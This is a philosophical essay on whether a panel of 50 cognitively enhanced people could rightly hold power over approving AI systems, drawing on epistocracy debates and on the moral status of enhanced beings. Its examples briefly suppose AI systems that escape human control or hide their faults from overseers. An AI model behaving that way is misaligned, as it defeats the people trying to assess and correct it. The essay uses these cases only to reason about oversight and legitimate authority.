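Even if the doubts about enhancement prove wrong, defenders of the panel still need an argument that better judgement justifies power over other people. Suppose the panel's 50 members judge AI systems better than anyone else, weigh evidence fairly and still care about the people they act for. If they estimate a 2% chance that a new system will escape human control, letting a less capable regulator approve it anyway can look reckless. But the smuggler in the airport queue also knew better than the customs officer, and that did not entitle the smuggler to open anyone's suitcase. Philosophers have looked for such an argument since Plato, though nearly all of them were considering kings and voters.

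### From knowing better to being in charge

Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, sets out the usual case for epistocracy using three claims from David Estlund, the philosopher who coined the term. The claims are that some political questions have correct answers, that some people know more of those answers than others, and that knowing more justifies giving those people authority over people who know less. Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a nutritionist may know what someone should eat and still have no right to make them eat it.

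In the panel's case, the first two claims are plausible on questions of fact. Whether the new system would escape has a correct answer, and the members are the best people to ask. It is less clear that there is a correct answer to how many new medicines would be worth a 2% risk. Even if there is one and the members know it, the last claim must also be true before they may impose that answer on anyone.

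In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagines two people who share a concern but disagree about what to do. One of them has to give way, and Mill thinks it more unjust for the better judgement to yield to the worse than the reverse. He does not extend this to private matters, where people may follow their own opinion however much wiser someone else is. An AI system that escaped control would endanger everyone, so overseeing AI is a shared concern.

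Mill wanted almost everyone to have a vote, but he wanted university graduates, members of the professions and others with proof of their education to have two or more. He thought that excluding people altogether would insult them, but that only a fool would be offended by the idea that some other people's opinions deserve more weight.

Mill also set conditions that the panel would struggle to meet. Ordinary people had to be able to understand the grounds for the extra votes and see that they were just. Even the poorest person had to be able to earn them by passing an examination. And the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else, because people whom nobody can resist stop listening to reasons. He thought the best position for any group was to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". A veto that nobody can overrule breaks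 that rule. An unenhanced person might also never pass the examination, however hard they studied, and if enhancement works only on embryos, no unenhanced adult could ever become eligible. Mill's argument better supports a larger body in which enhanced members have extra votes but the others can still outvote them.

Brennan argues that everyone has a right not to have their life, liberty or property taken by force, or their prospects significantly changed, because of an incompetent decision. He calls this the competence principle and supports it with the example of a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence, because of a conspiracy theory, or out of religious hatred. Such a verdict has no authority, even if the defendant is guilty. He argues that voters hold the same kind of power as jurors, so people should have to show basic political knowledge before they may vote.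 This test would sometimes exclude the wrong people, but so does a minimum voting age, and he thinks universal suffrage is the greater injustice.

This argument avoids the expert/boss fallacy, because it requires only that incompetent people should not be in charge. That makes it easier to defend but less useful to the panel. Unenhanced regulators who could not tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one would be like Brennan's example of a physician who lets a witchdoctor choose a patient's medicine. They would be wrong to approve the system even if it turned out to be harmless. But disqualifying them does not give anyone else the right to decide, and Brennan says that the principle leaves open whether there should be bosses at all. One could equally conclude that nobody may approve the system. The enhanced would need a further argument to show that they may approve it over the objections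 of people who would rather not take the risk.

### When it makes sense to obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the strongest support for the panel. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. According to his "service conception", authorities exist to serve the people under them. Someone has authority over you if two conditions hold. You must act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by deciding for yourself, and getting the right answer must matter more than making your own choice. A friend who is an excellent judge of character therefore still has no authority over whom you marry. When both conditions hold, the directive replaces your own judgement instead of being one more opinion to weigh, as when air traffic control instructs a pilot.

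Raz's theory fits the panel well, though he was not writing about AI. A company already has a compelling reason not to release a system that would kill people. If the panel can detect the danger and the company's engineers cannot, the company follows that reason better by obeying the panel. Avoiding a catastrophe also matters more than letting each company make up its own mind. Nobody has to treat the panel's members as superior people, because they have authority only over questions they can judge better than others. They could decide whether a system is safe, for example, but not which diseases it should be used to study first.

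Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that these are reasons of the wrong kind. If following a neighbour's instructions about your savings would make you rich, you would be foolish to ignore them, but the neighbour could not demand that you obey or hold you to account if you did not. Similarly, a company that ignored the panel might act recklessly and wrong the public without owing the panel obedience. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* adds that Raz's test does not correctly identify when a democratic authority is legitimate. People usually think that a fairly elected parliament can bind those who voted against it, including the few who understood the issue better than the majority. If they are right, the law's authority comes from something other than superior judgement.

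Raz's test also gives an awkward result when people's reasons differ. A patient who will die without a new medicine has stronger reasons to accept the 2% risk than a healthy neighbour. If the panel blocks the system, it might help the neighbour to act on good reasons but prevent the patient from doing so. The panel would then have authority over the neighbour but not the patient, although its decision has to cover both.

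### Why Estlund would still refuse

In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund supposes that some people would rule more wisely than others, but denies that they could justify their power on that basis. His argument relies on a version of public reason, the requirement that political power be justified by reasons all reasonable citizens can accept. He calls an objection "qualified" if it counts against a form of rule, and holds that no form of rule is justified if there is a qualified objection to it. Someone who rejects a government because it does not make him king, or because it gives too much power to the fairies, does not have a qualified objection. But a mistaken objection can still be qualified. Estlund deliberately does not specify exactly which objections qualify.

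Estlund next proposes a bar on "invidious comparisons", meaning appeals to some citizens' superior wisdom. People reasonably disagree about who is wise. Someone who denies that the pope has special moral knowledge may be wrong without being crazy or vicious, so the pope's wisdom cannot justify ruling that person. Estlund assumes this step without trying to prove it.

Education is the hardest case for Estlund. Hardly anyone could reasonably deny that people govern better if they can read, know some history and economics, and understand how their government works. It seems to follow that the educated should have more votes. Estlund replies that a reasonable person can accept that a well-educated population will, other things equal, tend to rule more wisely, but still reject the claim that a country where only some people are well educated would be better ruled if those people had more votes.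 The educated may differ from everyone else in other ways that affect how well they would rule.

The demographic objection is that educated people may be more likely than others to have some feature that damages their judgement and cancels the benefit of their education. For example, graduates have come disproportionately from certain races and classes, and even well-meaning people see politics partly from their own position. The obvious fix is to give the extra votes to a group of graduates who match the population in race, class and gender. If a critic then mentions religion, the designers can correct for that too. But the critic may next suspect that the corrected group still contains unusually many racists, which nobody can realistically measure. Finally, the critic may say only that the group might have some harmful feature nobody has thought of. Estlund suggests, for instance, that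 educated people might for some obscure reason be more sexually frustrated and rule like puritans. Given how privileged groups have ruled in the past, he does not think even this last worry is unreasonable. If he is right, the worry defeats the justification for the extra votes, even if many other reasonable people don't share it.

Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, restate the problem as one of selection bias. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to those already at risk. Similarly, knowledge could improve every voter's judgement and the knowledgeable could still vote worse on average if, for instance, the people who bother to learn each party's policies are partisans looking for arguments against their opponents. In a later paper, *Does the Demographic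 Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Brennan replies that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection and that against the others it relies on questionable factual assumptions. But Ingham and Wiens claim only that nobody has given a good reason to expect the knowledgeable to rule better, not that they would rule worse.

### Enhanced instead of educated

Estlund does not discuss enhancement or AI, but his argument can be adapted to both. One can reasonably accept that a population with more enhanced people would, other things equal, judge AI more wisely, and still reasonably deny that, if only 50 people were enhanced, giving those 50 power over AI would improve its oversight.

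A critic has several reasons to distrust enhanced overseers. Current genetic scores work best for people of European descent, and the first people to use an expensive new technology are likely to be rich. Even if the organisers corrected for ancestry and wealth, the critic might suspect that volunteers for brain alteration are unusually willing to gamble, including with other people's safety. Volunteers might also have fixed opinions about AI. If these made them 15 percentage points less likely than average to judge an AI system correctly, an enhancement that added 10 points would still leave them 5 points below average. If the organisers could rule out these problems too, the critic could still fear a harmful feature that nobody has thought of. This fear is more reasonable about enhancement than about schooling, because societies have had centuries to observe educated people and because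 a change to the brain could itself cause the harm.

In other ways the objection is weaker against the panel than against Mill's graduates. Some of the panel's work resembles engineering. Ingham and Wiens accept that engineers should choose between two designs for a bridge, because few traits that accompany engineering knowledge would lead them to choose the worse one, and rules can exclude people with a conflict of interest. Examiners could test the panel by planting faults in AI systems and counting how many the members found. Any hidden biases that affected the members' work would also affect their scores. A long record of success would make it hard to argue that some unknown trait cancels out their ability, at least for faults like the ones in the test. But no one could build a similar test for how much risk a new medicine is worth, because people disagree about the right answers.

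The size of the advantage also matters. It is easy to imagine a bias that outweighs the benefit of a university degree, but harder to imagine one that outweighs the difference between an average student and someone more intelligent than von Neumann. The critic can answer that greater intelligence might also make a shared bias more harmful. Both replies are reasonable, which is enough for Estlund's purposes, but the critic's becomes less convincing with every test the panel passes.

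A lottery might remove the selection bias. Ingham and Wiens discuss a proposal by the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra to draw citizens at random, train them and let only them vote. Because they are chosen at random, they should differ from everyone else only in their training. Ingham and Wiens warn that the bias can return if the organisers exclude those who fail an examination, as Brennan suggests. A government could adapt the proposal to the panel by drawing 50 people by lot and enhancing them. But many would presumably refuse a brain operation, and those who accepted would again be an unusual group. Fifty people are also too few to represent everyone. If a minority makes up 2% of the population, about 36% of panels drawn this way would have no member from it.

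Another weakness of the demographic objection is that the alternatives to the panel may be open to it too. Adam Gibbons argues in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* (2025) that ordinary voters may also have hidden features that damage their judgement, so the objection gives no reason to expect better decisions from replacing an existing body of experts, such as a central bank, with a more democratic one. Estlund admits that his argument does not defend equal voting, and he is not sure that he would object to the greater power of judges and appointed officials. Unelected company executives now make most of the decisions about which AI systems to train. They are no more representative than the panel would be, and their companies profit from the systems they approve. Someone who rejects the panel on demographic grounds should therefore object to the executives as well.

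### When a crowd beats its wisest member

Defenders of the panel also have to show it is wiser than every group that could replace it, including groups that contain the whole panel. Estlund takes this point from Aristotle. The best student in a school would score higher on a test with help from the next few best students than alone, even though each helper lowers the group's average ability. Similarly, enhanced people might judge AI systems better if they worked with nurses, programmers and factory inspectors who know things they do not.

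The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a modern version of this argument in *Democratic Reason* (2012). She argues that a group's success depends on how differently its members think as well as how able they are, and that a larger group usually contains more ways of thinking. This raises a serious concern about 50 people who have gone through the same procedure and spend most of their time together. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* offers a more modest reason to include others. People may not always be the best judges of their own interests, but any discussion of those interests should still include them.

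Aristotle allowed an exception for a person so much wiser than everyone else that consulting others could only do harm. He thought that person ought to rule, and that it would be ridiculous for the others to claim authority over them. Advocates of enhancement could say that they hope to create exactly this kind of person.

Aristotle had in mind people who pool what they know. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out a separate reason to prefer larger groups, which applies to voting and has a similar exception. Suppose judges vote independently on whether an AI system is safe, and the majority decides. If each of three judges is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). A majority of three enhanced judges who are each right 85% of the time is therefore right about 94% of the time. Twenty-five ordinary judges who are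 each right only 65% of the time do just as well. On a harder question, the individual rates might fall to 70% for the enhanced judges and 45% for the ordinary ones.

| Who votes | Majority right, easier question | Majority right, harder question |
|---|---|---|
| 3 enhanced judges | 94% | 78% |
| 25 ordinary judges | 94% | 31% |
| All 28, with equal votes and a coin toss for ties | 97% | 40% |

On the easier question, everyone together does better than either group alone, as Aristotle would expect. Mill's extra votes would help only slightly, since the best weighting, about 2.8 votes for each enhanced judge, raises the result from 97% to 98%. On the harder question, the ordinary judges are wrong more often than right, so adding more makes the majority worse, and the three enhanced judges would do best to ignore them. Nobody may know beforehand which kind of question they face, and an AI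 system that hides its faults could make a hard question look easy.

The figures are also correct only if the judges make their mistakes independently. If the three enhanced judges had trained together and always made the same errors, their majority would be right only 85% of the time on the easier question, and a panel of 50 such people would do no better. Ordinary judges who all relied on the same misleading news report would have the same problem.

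Aristotle argued that a crowd can know more than a few wise people, but even when it does, its members do not automatically deserve a vote. Estlund points out that the wise could listen to everyone and then vote among themselves. Aristotle's argument is therefore a reason for a panel of enhanced humans to consult widely, but it doesn't give anyone outside the panel a right to overrule it.

### Virtue as a qualification

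So far the panel's claim has rested mainly on intelligence. Some philosophers have also proposed moral enhancement, which would use drugs, implants or genetic changes to make people more altruistic or just. Sparrow (2014), in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, thinks such methods are unlikely to work but argues that they would threaten political equality if they did. He argues that the morally enhanced would have a claim to extra political say unless something outweighed it, even if their moral status were no higher than anyone else's.

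Sparrow tests this claim against several theories of democracy. In one, elites always govern and elections merely let the public choose between them. Little would then be lost if every candidate had to be morally enhanced, and the winners would be more likely to serve the public. In another, democracy is valuable because majorities tend to find correct answers. But voters in large democracies get their information from the same few media sources, so their judgements are not independent, and a morally enhanced group might do better. In a third, democracy is valuable because of public discussion. Not everyone can take an equal part in it, and giving extra weight to people who recognise good moral arguments and resist self-interest could improve the result. Sparrow notes that the case for a biomedical elite would be strongest if its members had both moral and cognitive enhancement. Advocates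 of choosing visibly altruistic people and then raising their intelligence want a similar combination.

Sparrow treats this as a reason to be wary of moral enhancement, because people who value equality have reason not to create a situation that would justify inequality. He also warns that a bogus science of enhancement could help keep an ordinary elite in power. People who had invested heavily in the procedure would be slow to admit that it had failed, and nobody could easily prove them wrong, because moral improvement is hard to measure and harder to check than greater intelligence.

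Ram-Tiktin, in *The Possible Effects of Moral Bioenhancement*, replies that political equality has never depended on ability. Most people think a judge is morally better than a convicted rapist, yet the judge has no greater civil rights. The judge's power to send the rapist to prison comes only from holding judicial office. Ram-Tiktin adds that a truly morally enhanced person would recognise everyone's equal worth and refuse political privileges.

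The last point assumes what Sparrow questions. If better moral judgement did justify extra power, the morally enhanced would see that too and accept the power as a duty, as Plato expected of his philosopher-rulers. The comparison with the judge is more convincing. Even if panel members were appointed for their ability, they could, like the judge and the customs officer, hold power only through an office whose limits other people set and can change. *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* argues that well-designed elections already work somewhat like this, bringing unusually competent people into government while avoiding the standard objections to epistocracy.

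### Guardianship

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by a minority with special knowledge and virtue "guardianship". In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he accepts that people sensibly leave many decisions to experts, but he distinguishes delegating a decision from giving up final control. A patient who lets a surgeon decide where to cut can still refuse the operation. Dahl also doubts that technical experts are especially able to decide which risks are worth taking, since that requires moral judgement as well as knowledge. On this view, a government could reasonably leave the 2% estimate to the panel, but giving the panel a veto that nobody could take back would amount to guardianship.

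Giving up final control has political drawbacks even if the guardians begin with good intentions. Goldstein, in *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem*, examines Brennan's proposal for a council of competent people who could veto laws. Historically, elites who feared a revolution could promise to share their wealth, but they could break the promise once the danger had passed. Giving everyone the vote made the promise credible, because elites could not easily take the vote back. A veto returns some of that power to people whose preferences differ from those of the typical voter. Goldstein says the size of this problem is unknown. It could be large for the panel, because a veto over AI systems might also become a veto over who benefits from them. If the members belonged to a wealthy class, a public promise to share those benefits would depend partly on their continued goodwill.

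Rule by guardians would have another drawback even if the guardians never abused their power. Hannon, in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, quotes Dahl's description of democracy as a gamble that a people who govern themselves "will learn how to act rightly". Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to government by an AI that decides better than any human, but that such a government would still leave a people too little opportunity to build up a record of moral achievement together. The same could be true of a commanding panel. If its members made all the important choices about AI, and made them well, everyone else would have better lives but could take no credit for how their society had handled the technology.

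Advocates of enhancement have a serious answer to the argument from learning. People learn to govern by making mistakes and correcting them, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, nobody would survive the first serious mistake. This danger is a good reason for someone to have the power to stop an AI system quickly, but a weaker reason to let the same people decide what AI should be used for, since a society can usually recover from a poor choice about which diseases to study first.

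## Would the enhanced still be everyone else's equals?

Dahl, like nearly everyone who has written about expert rule, assumed that experts and the people they rule are moral equals. Nobody thinks that knowing more about surgery makes a surgeon's life matter more than a patient's. Enhancement might change this. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political theorist Francis Fukuyama argued that equal rights depend on a nature that all humans share, and feared that biotechnology would undermine equality by altering that nature.

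The panel's members would all be enhanced, but they would weigh risks to both enhanced and unenhanced people. They could give extra weight to the interests of enhanced people, or decide that unenhanced people were no longer competent to run their own lives. Either could happen without the other. For instance, most people think a child's life matters as much as an adult's but still don't let children sign contracts.

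### Lives that count for more

Moral status is how much a being's interests and rights count for their own sake. Most people think a person has more of it than a dog, so a rescuer who can carry only one of them out of a burning building should choose the person. Philosophers often explain the difference by mental capacities, such as being aware of oneself or acting for reasons. But some people have more of these capacities than others, so it might seem that those people count for more.

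On a graded view, moral status rises with cognitive ability, so the enhanced would have higher status than everyone else, just as a brilliant person would have a stronger right to life than a dull one. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, says he knows of nobody who holds this view. The usual alternative is a threshold view, on which anyone whose capacities reach a certain level has full status, and exceeding that level makes no difference.

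In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan defends a threshold view of moral status. His "moral equality assumption" is that everyone with the characteristics sufficient to be a person has the same moral status. Drawing on the Kantian tradition, he takes these characteristics to be the abilities to act on reasons and to hold each other to account by asking for reasons and giving them. People already differ greatly in these abilities, yet no one concludes that better reasoners have stronger basic rights. Buchanan therefore expects that an enhanced person would still be a person, not a being of some higher kind. He admits that higher kinds might exist even though people cannot imagine them, but he finds the idea unconvincing until someone describes what would qualify a being for the higher status.

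Many lives could depend on whether Buchanan is right. Suppose that 10,000 enhanced people have a fatal brain disease caused by their enhancement, and that a new AI system would certainly find a cure. The panel estimates a 2% chance that the system would escape control and kill 600,000 unenhanced people, which makes 12,000 expected deaths. If everyone counts equally, the expected deaths outnumber the lives saved, and the panel has a strong reason to refuse. But if an enhanced life counts for a quarter more than an ordinary one, the patients count for as much as 12,500 ordinary people, more than the expected deaths, which favours approval. On Buchanan's view, the panel may not give the patients that extra weight.

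### The case for post-persons

A post-person is a hypothetical enhanced being with a higher moral status than ordinary persons. Nicholas Agar (2012) argues in *Why Is It Possible to Enhance Moral Status and Why Doing So Is Wrong?* that such beings are possible. He accepts that all existing people are equals, but points out that either of two kinds of threshold would explain this. Above a strong threshold, no improvement ever affects status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference, but very large ones might. Equality among existing people therefore does not rule out a higher status, just as a language school can put students with a range of intermediate Spanish in one class and still have an advanced class.

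Agar also explains why nobody can describe the higher status. If a way of reasoning gives post-persons their status, then anyone who fully understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already be a post-person. Similarly, someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof. Ordinary people would therefore be unable to describe post-persons even if such beings were possible, so their failure to do so is little evidence that post-persons are impossible.

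Agar's positive evidence is that the range of mental ability observed so far already includes three different moral statuses, those of rocks, sentient animals and persons. Practical reasoning seems to have no upper limit, unlike knowledge of English, since nobody can know more of the language than all its speakers put together. Agar thinks the vast range above human ability probably contains at least one further status. He compares this to the argument that intelligent life probably exists on other planets, which starts from only one known case.

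The philosopher Michael Hauskeller replies that people mostly use "moral status" as shorthand for particular differences in capacity that strike them as morally relevant. Rocks have no status because they cannot feel or think, so nobody can hurt them. If Hauskeller is right, Agar's three cases each have their own explanation and don't form a series that might continue upwards. Anyone who wants to add a fourth must name a further capacity and explain why it matters. I think this is the right reply to the pattern, though someone might still find such a capacity.

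McMahan suggests two capacities that might give enhanced beings a higher moral status than ours. The first is free will, in the strong sense that nothing before a choice determines it. Many people have believed that humans outrank animals because only humans have it. If the idea is coherent, and humans turn out to lack such freedom while some enhanced beings would have it, those beings would have what people thought made humans special. The second is the ability to experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view, which would be better for moral judgement than empathy. McMahan says these speculations prove nothing, but he finds it "too congenial to be true" that there is only one threshold of moral status, with all humans above it and all animals below.

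McMahan also explains what a higher status would mean in practice. Few people believe that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the consequences, so each person's protection against being killed is a matter of degree. Suppose killing one innocent person would be permissible if it were the only way to stop others from murdering about 1,000 people. If some beings had a higher status, saving 900 of them might be enough to justify killing one ordinary person, while killing one of them might require saving 2,000 ordinary people. He does not use these figures as weights for adding up lives, but a panel that did would get opposite answers about the brain disease depending on which ratio it used. The ratio of 1,000 to 900 is too small to justify approving the AI system, while the ratio of 2,000 to 1,000 is more than enough.

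However, McMahan is imagining beings whose mental capacities are further above ours than ours are above those of the cleverest animals. The people Yudkowsky and Soares hope for would be a step or two beyond von Neumann, and nobody thinks that von Neumann's life was worth more than his neighbours'. Under Agar's weak threshold, differences across the existing human range also count as moderate. A gain of 45 IQ points would leave most people within that range and the rest only somewhat above it. Even if Agar is right about post-persons, the members of a panel of such people would have no good reason to think that any of them was a post-person.

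The gap could grow over time, though. *Weak transhumanism* proposes reaching radical enhancement through a series of moderate enhancements, each small compared with the person's own starting point. The gradual approach is meant to protect people from losing their identity or values in a sudden change, but it doesn't narrow the gap between them and people who were never enhanced, and moral status depends on that comparison. Merging with AI might also take people far beyond the human range.

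### Just sacrifices

Agar worries mainly about what post-persons could rightly do. Fukuyama feared that enhanced people would enslave everyone else, but Agar assumes that post-persons would treat ordinary people exactly as they deserve, and he thinks even that would be bad. In what he calls a supreme emergency, such as a nuclear accident that threatens a town, it may be right to sacrifice a few people to save many. In a supreme opportunity, the sacrifice would bring a large benefit instead of preventing a disaster. People don't think they may kill one another for such benefits, but they run lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases.

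Agar considers two explanations for the protection people now have. They may have it because they can reason, in which case they would keep it whoever else existed. Or they may have it because nobody has a higher status, in which case they would lose it when post-persons arrived. Agar favours the second explanation because of how people treat animals. A panel that agreed with him could approve the AI system in the example even if the brain disease were only painful, because a large enough benefit to post-persons might justify the deaths of ordinary people.

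He adds that ordinary people should defer to sincere enhanced beings about who has the higher status. A student, for instance, can accept a better mathematician's word that 0.999 recurring equals 1, even if it still seems absurd. The panel should be least willing to use this part of the argument, because its members would be deciding that their own lives mattered more, whereas the mathematician gains nothing from the answer. McMahan's suspicion of congenial conclusions applies equally to them, since even sincere members could be biased in their own favour.

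According to Agar, ordinary people could not complain when post-persons sacrificed them justly, but they could complain about the earlier decision to create post-persons. He argues that nobody has a duty to create beings whose needs would come before everyone else's, so he thinks it wrong to take even a moderate risk of creating them. *The perils of post persons* calls this conclusion eminently sensible. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons may be possible but disputes the rest of Agar's argument. Agar expects ordinary people to be worse off overall, by analogy with monkeys, who are worse off because humans exist. Douglas replies that humans often mistreat monkeys, while Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. If justice required post-persons to compensate the people they harmed, those people might not be worse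 off.

Douglas also argues that creating post-persons might be right even if ordinary people were worse off as a result. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to bring persons into a world of only animals. The animals would suffer, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is far from clear that creating them would be wrong. Post-persons might have even better lives. If they began as ordinary people, they would also benefit from the change, since it would become harder to justify sacrificing them. Hauskeller likewise denies that creating post-persons would be wrong.

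This may justify creating post-persons, but it is a poor reason to put them in charge of everyone's safety. The panel would be meant to act for the unenhanced as well as the enhanced. If it can justify an unenhanced person's loss only by saying that someone else's splendid life outweighs it, it is no longer acting for that person. Offering compensation is a better answer, but money or medicine would be no use to the 600,000 people who might die.

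### Equal status, unequal stakes

David DeGrazia thinks Buchanan's view is unstable. He imagines enhanced people in 2145 who typically speak ten or twelve languages, remember their early childhoods clearly, and notice their own biases with little effort. They are impartial whenever morality requires it and regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. To them, ordinary people seem haphazard moral agents who can't be relied on to reach sound judgements. DeGrazia argues that the enhanced would have about as much reason to rank themselves above ordinary people as ordinary people have to rank themselves above animals. Buchanan would point out that ordinary people can give and answer for reasons. DeGrazia replies that a trained dog is slightly accountable too, and few people think this makes the dog their equal.

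Buchanan answers that the people of 2145 would be more admirable than ordinary people without having a higher status. An ordinary adult can be held to account for their reasons, which is not true of even the cleverest dog. Once someone has that capacity, others must reason with them rather than manipulate them like an object. Buchanan cannot see how having more of the capacity could matter morally as much as having it at all. He adds that if DeGrazia wants a second threshold, DeGrazia must explain where it lies.

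DeGrazia is tentatively inclined to give up levels of moral status altogether, and with them any second threshold. On this view, every being that can feel has the same status, but some have more at stake. If four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four of them, the people may throw the dog overboard because it would lose less by dying, even though its interests matter as much as theirs.

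This would stop the panel from claiming a higher rank, but Douglas points out in a separate commentary that it might not stop the panel from favouring the enhanced. If enhanced people had longer and richer lives, they would have more to lose, so the panel could approve the system that cures the brain disease while sincerely insisting that everyone was equal. To prevent this, the panel would need rules on which differences in stakes may count. A disease that kills people at 20 may deserve priority over one that kills them at 90, but a hospital that ranked patients by their capacity to enjoy mathematics or music would shock most people.

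Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Agar's. Gray bases moral status on vulnerability and expects enhanced people to gain direct control over their mental states, perhaps with implants that use light to switch brain cells on and off. Gray argues that people who could dampen pain or choose to feel calm would be less vulnerable than everyone else, and so would have lower moral status. On this view, the panel should give its own members' interests less weight than other people's. But an enhancement that only raised intelligence would not make anyone less vulnerable to disease or death. Gray's argument is also hard to accept in ordinary cases, since a calm person who rarely feels pain does not seem to matter less than an anxious one.

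### Too simple for a complicated world

Buchanan is more worried about rights than about moral status. Gray recounts Buchanan's comparison with bridge players, who may leave out someone who can play only Go Fish, a simple children's game, because that person could not usefully take part. Enhanced people might similarly develop kinds of work and politics that unenhanced people could not join. They might also restrict unenhanced people's choices to protect them, while agreeing that everyone has the same moral status.

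In *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Daniel Wikler argues that the enhanced could restrict everyone else's freedom on grounds liberal societies already accept. Courts sometimes prevent adults with serious cognitive disabilities from managing their own money, to protect them from harm. The more acceptable justification for this is that people may run their own lives once they have enough ability to do it without serious harm, and that extra intelligence earns nobody extra freedom. Hardly anyone would argue instead that more intelligent people may control less intelligent ones, because a genius could then control everyone else. The standard of having enough ability seems to protect everyone of ordinary ability.

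But how much ability a person needs to count as competent depends on how complicated life is. Someone who copes well on a farm may be unable to deal with the loans, leases and tax forms of a large city. Ordinary adults count as competent partly because society sets them tasks that people like them can manage. If most people were enhanced, they might redesign banking, medicine and law to suit their own abilities. Unenhanced people would then become incompetent without having changed, and the majority could restrict their freedom for the same reason that courts now restrict the freedom of people with cognitive disabilities. The unenhanced might claim a right to live in a simpler society, but they do not now grant that right to people who find present society too difficult.

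*Moral enhancement and those left behind* makes a similar point about praise and blame. If most people became morally better, the standards for good behaviour would rise, and unenhanced people would find it harder to do anything praiseworthy or avoid doing something blameworthy.

Gentzel defends the unenhanced, or "cognitive normals", by appealing to classical liberalism. Gentzel argues that it allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not allow the enhanced to do the same to people of normal ability. This argument works only if the standard of competence stays the same as society becomes more complicated. Mill offers one possible standard in *On Liberty* (1859), where he says that people are entitled to liberty once conviction or persuasion can guide them to improve themselves. Under this standard, an unenhanced adult who didn't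 understand every clause of a complicated loan would still have the right to decide whether to take it, as long as someone could explain the danger and the adult could take the explanation into account.

A fixed standard like Mill's gives little protection if the people in power decide who meets it. Mill excluded children, but also whole peoples he considered backward, and he spent most of his career working for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

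One could also challenge Wikler's starting point. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires governments to recognise that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them the support they need to use it. Many adults with cognitive disabilities already vote, work and marry with such support. If this is the right way to treat people who find society too complicated, enhanced people would owe the unenhanced clear explanations and good advisers before considering taking any decision away from them. This seems to me a stronger defence than Gentzel's, because it works even if the unenhanced really do find society too complicated. It also implies that people of ordinary ability should treat people with cognitive disabilities now as they would later want the enhanced to treat them.

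### Fifty people are not a majority

Wikler's argument depends on the enhanced being numerous. A majority can pass laws, and its needs influence how difficult daily life is. Fifty enhanced people among eight billion others would have neither advantage. Banks would still design loans for unenhanced people, who would be nearly all their customers, and the panel's existence wouldn't make any ordinary adult less competent.

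The panel could still say that unenhanced people were incompetent at one task, judging advanced AI systems. That might be true, but it would not justify much. Most people are incompetent to fly an airliner. The law keeps them out of the cockpit, mainly to protect the passengers, but it doesn't take away their right to vote or choose their own doctor. Similarly, a panel that stopped a company from training a dangerous system would be protecting everyone else from the company, and would not need to claim that the company's managers could not look after themselves.

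Wikler's argument would matter more if the panel began protecting people from their own choices. Suppose it banned the public from using an AI system for financial advice because it thought unenhanced people would trust the system too readily. The members might be right about the risk, but each user would know more than they did about his or her own debts, family and hopes. The panel could instead require the system to carry a warning or explain its advice, and let people decide for themselves.

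A small panel that controlled AI could also gain the influence that Wikler attributes to a majority. A panel with the power to command might approve AI systems that ran courts, banks and hospitals in ways only enhanced people could follow. Daily life would then become too complicated for almost everyone, and the panel could cite their confusion as a reason to make more decisions for them. A panel with only a veto would find this harder to do deliberately, but it could get the same result by approving every system that made life more complicated and blocking those that made it simpler.

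An elite could also gain power without a majority if ordinary people came to look unfit to decide. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) considers how even a decent liberal democracy might divide into an enhanced elite and a vast ordinary underclass. In his account, cognitive biases, social distrust and people's resistance to knowledge contribute to the division. A panel whose warnings the public had ignored could easily point to these failings as proof that the public should no longer have a say.

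### Drawing the line

Equal status and equal liberty both seem to need a threshold above which differences in ability do not affect a person's basic standing. John Rawls gives the best-known account of one in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He bases equality on what he calls a range property, which everyone above a minimum has equally, however far above it they are. For example, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are closer to the centre. Rawls thinks people are equals in this way if they have at least a minimum capacity for a conception of a good life and a sense of justice.

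Some critics doubt that people share anything that could support such a claim. Russell Blackford, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, doubts the claim that people have equal moral worth because they have an equal capacity for moral agency. People differ in talent and virtue. He still thinks it makes sense to embrace social equality as an ideal, and to assume that other adults can tell right from wrong and shape their own lives. Rawls can accept that people's capacities differ, since the range property requires only that everyone have enough.

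Stan Husi's objection is harder to answer. As Gray explains it, a being slightly below the line would have a much lower status than one on it, but a being far above the line would have no higher status. Husi finds this asymmetry too implausible to accept without compelling reasons.

There may be such reasons, because a capacity that serves a purpose often matters only up to the level the purpose requires. A bridge must be able to hold a loaded lorry before it can open to lorries, but making it ten times stronger would not make it any more open. If moral standing depends on being able to understand and answer reasons, then anyone who can do this has what is needed, and doing it brilliantly adds nothing to their standing. The exact threshold will still be somewhat arbitrary, like a voting age of 18. That is a problem for beings close to the threshold, but ordinary adults are well above it.

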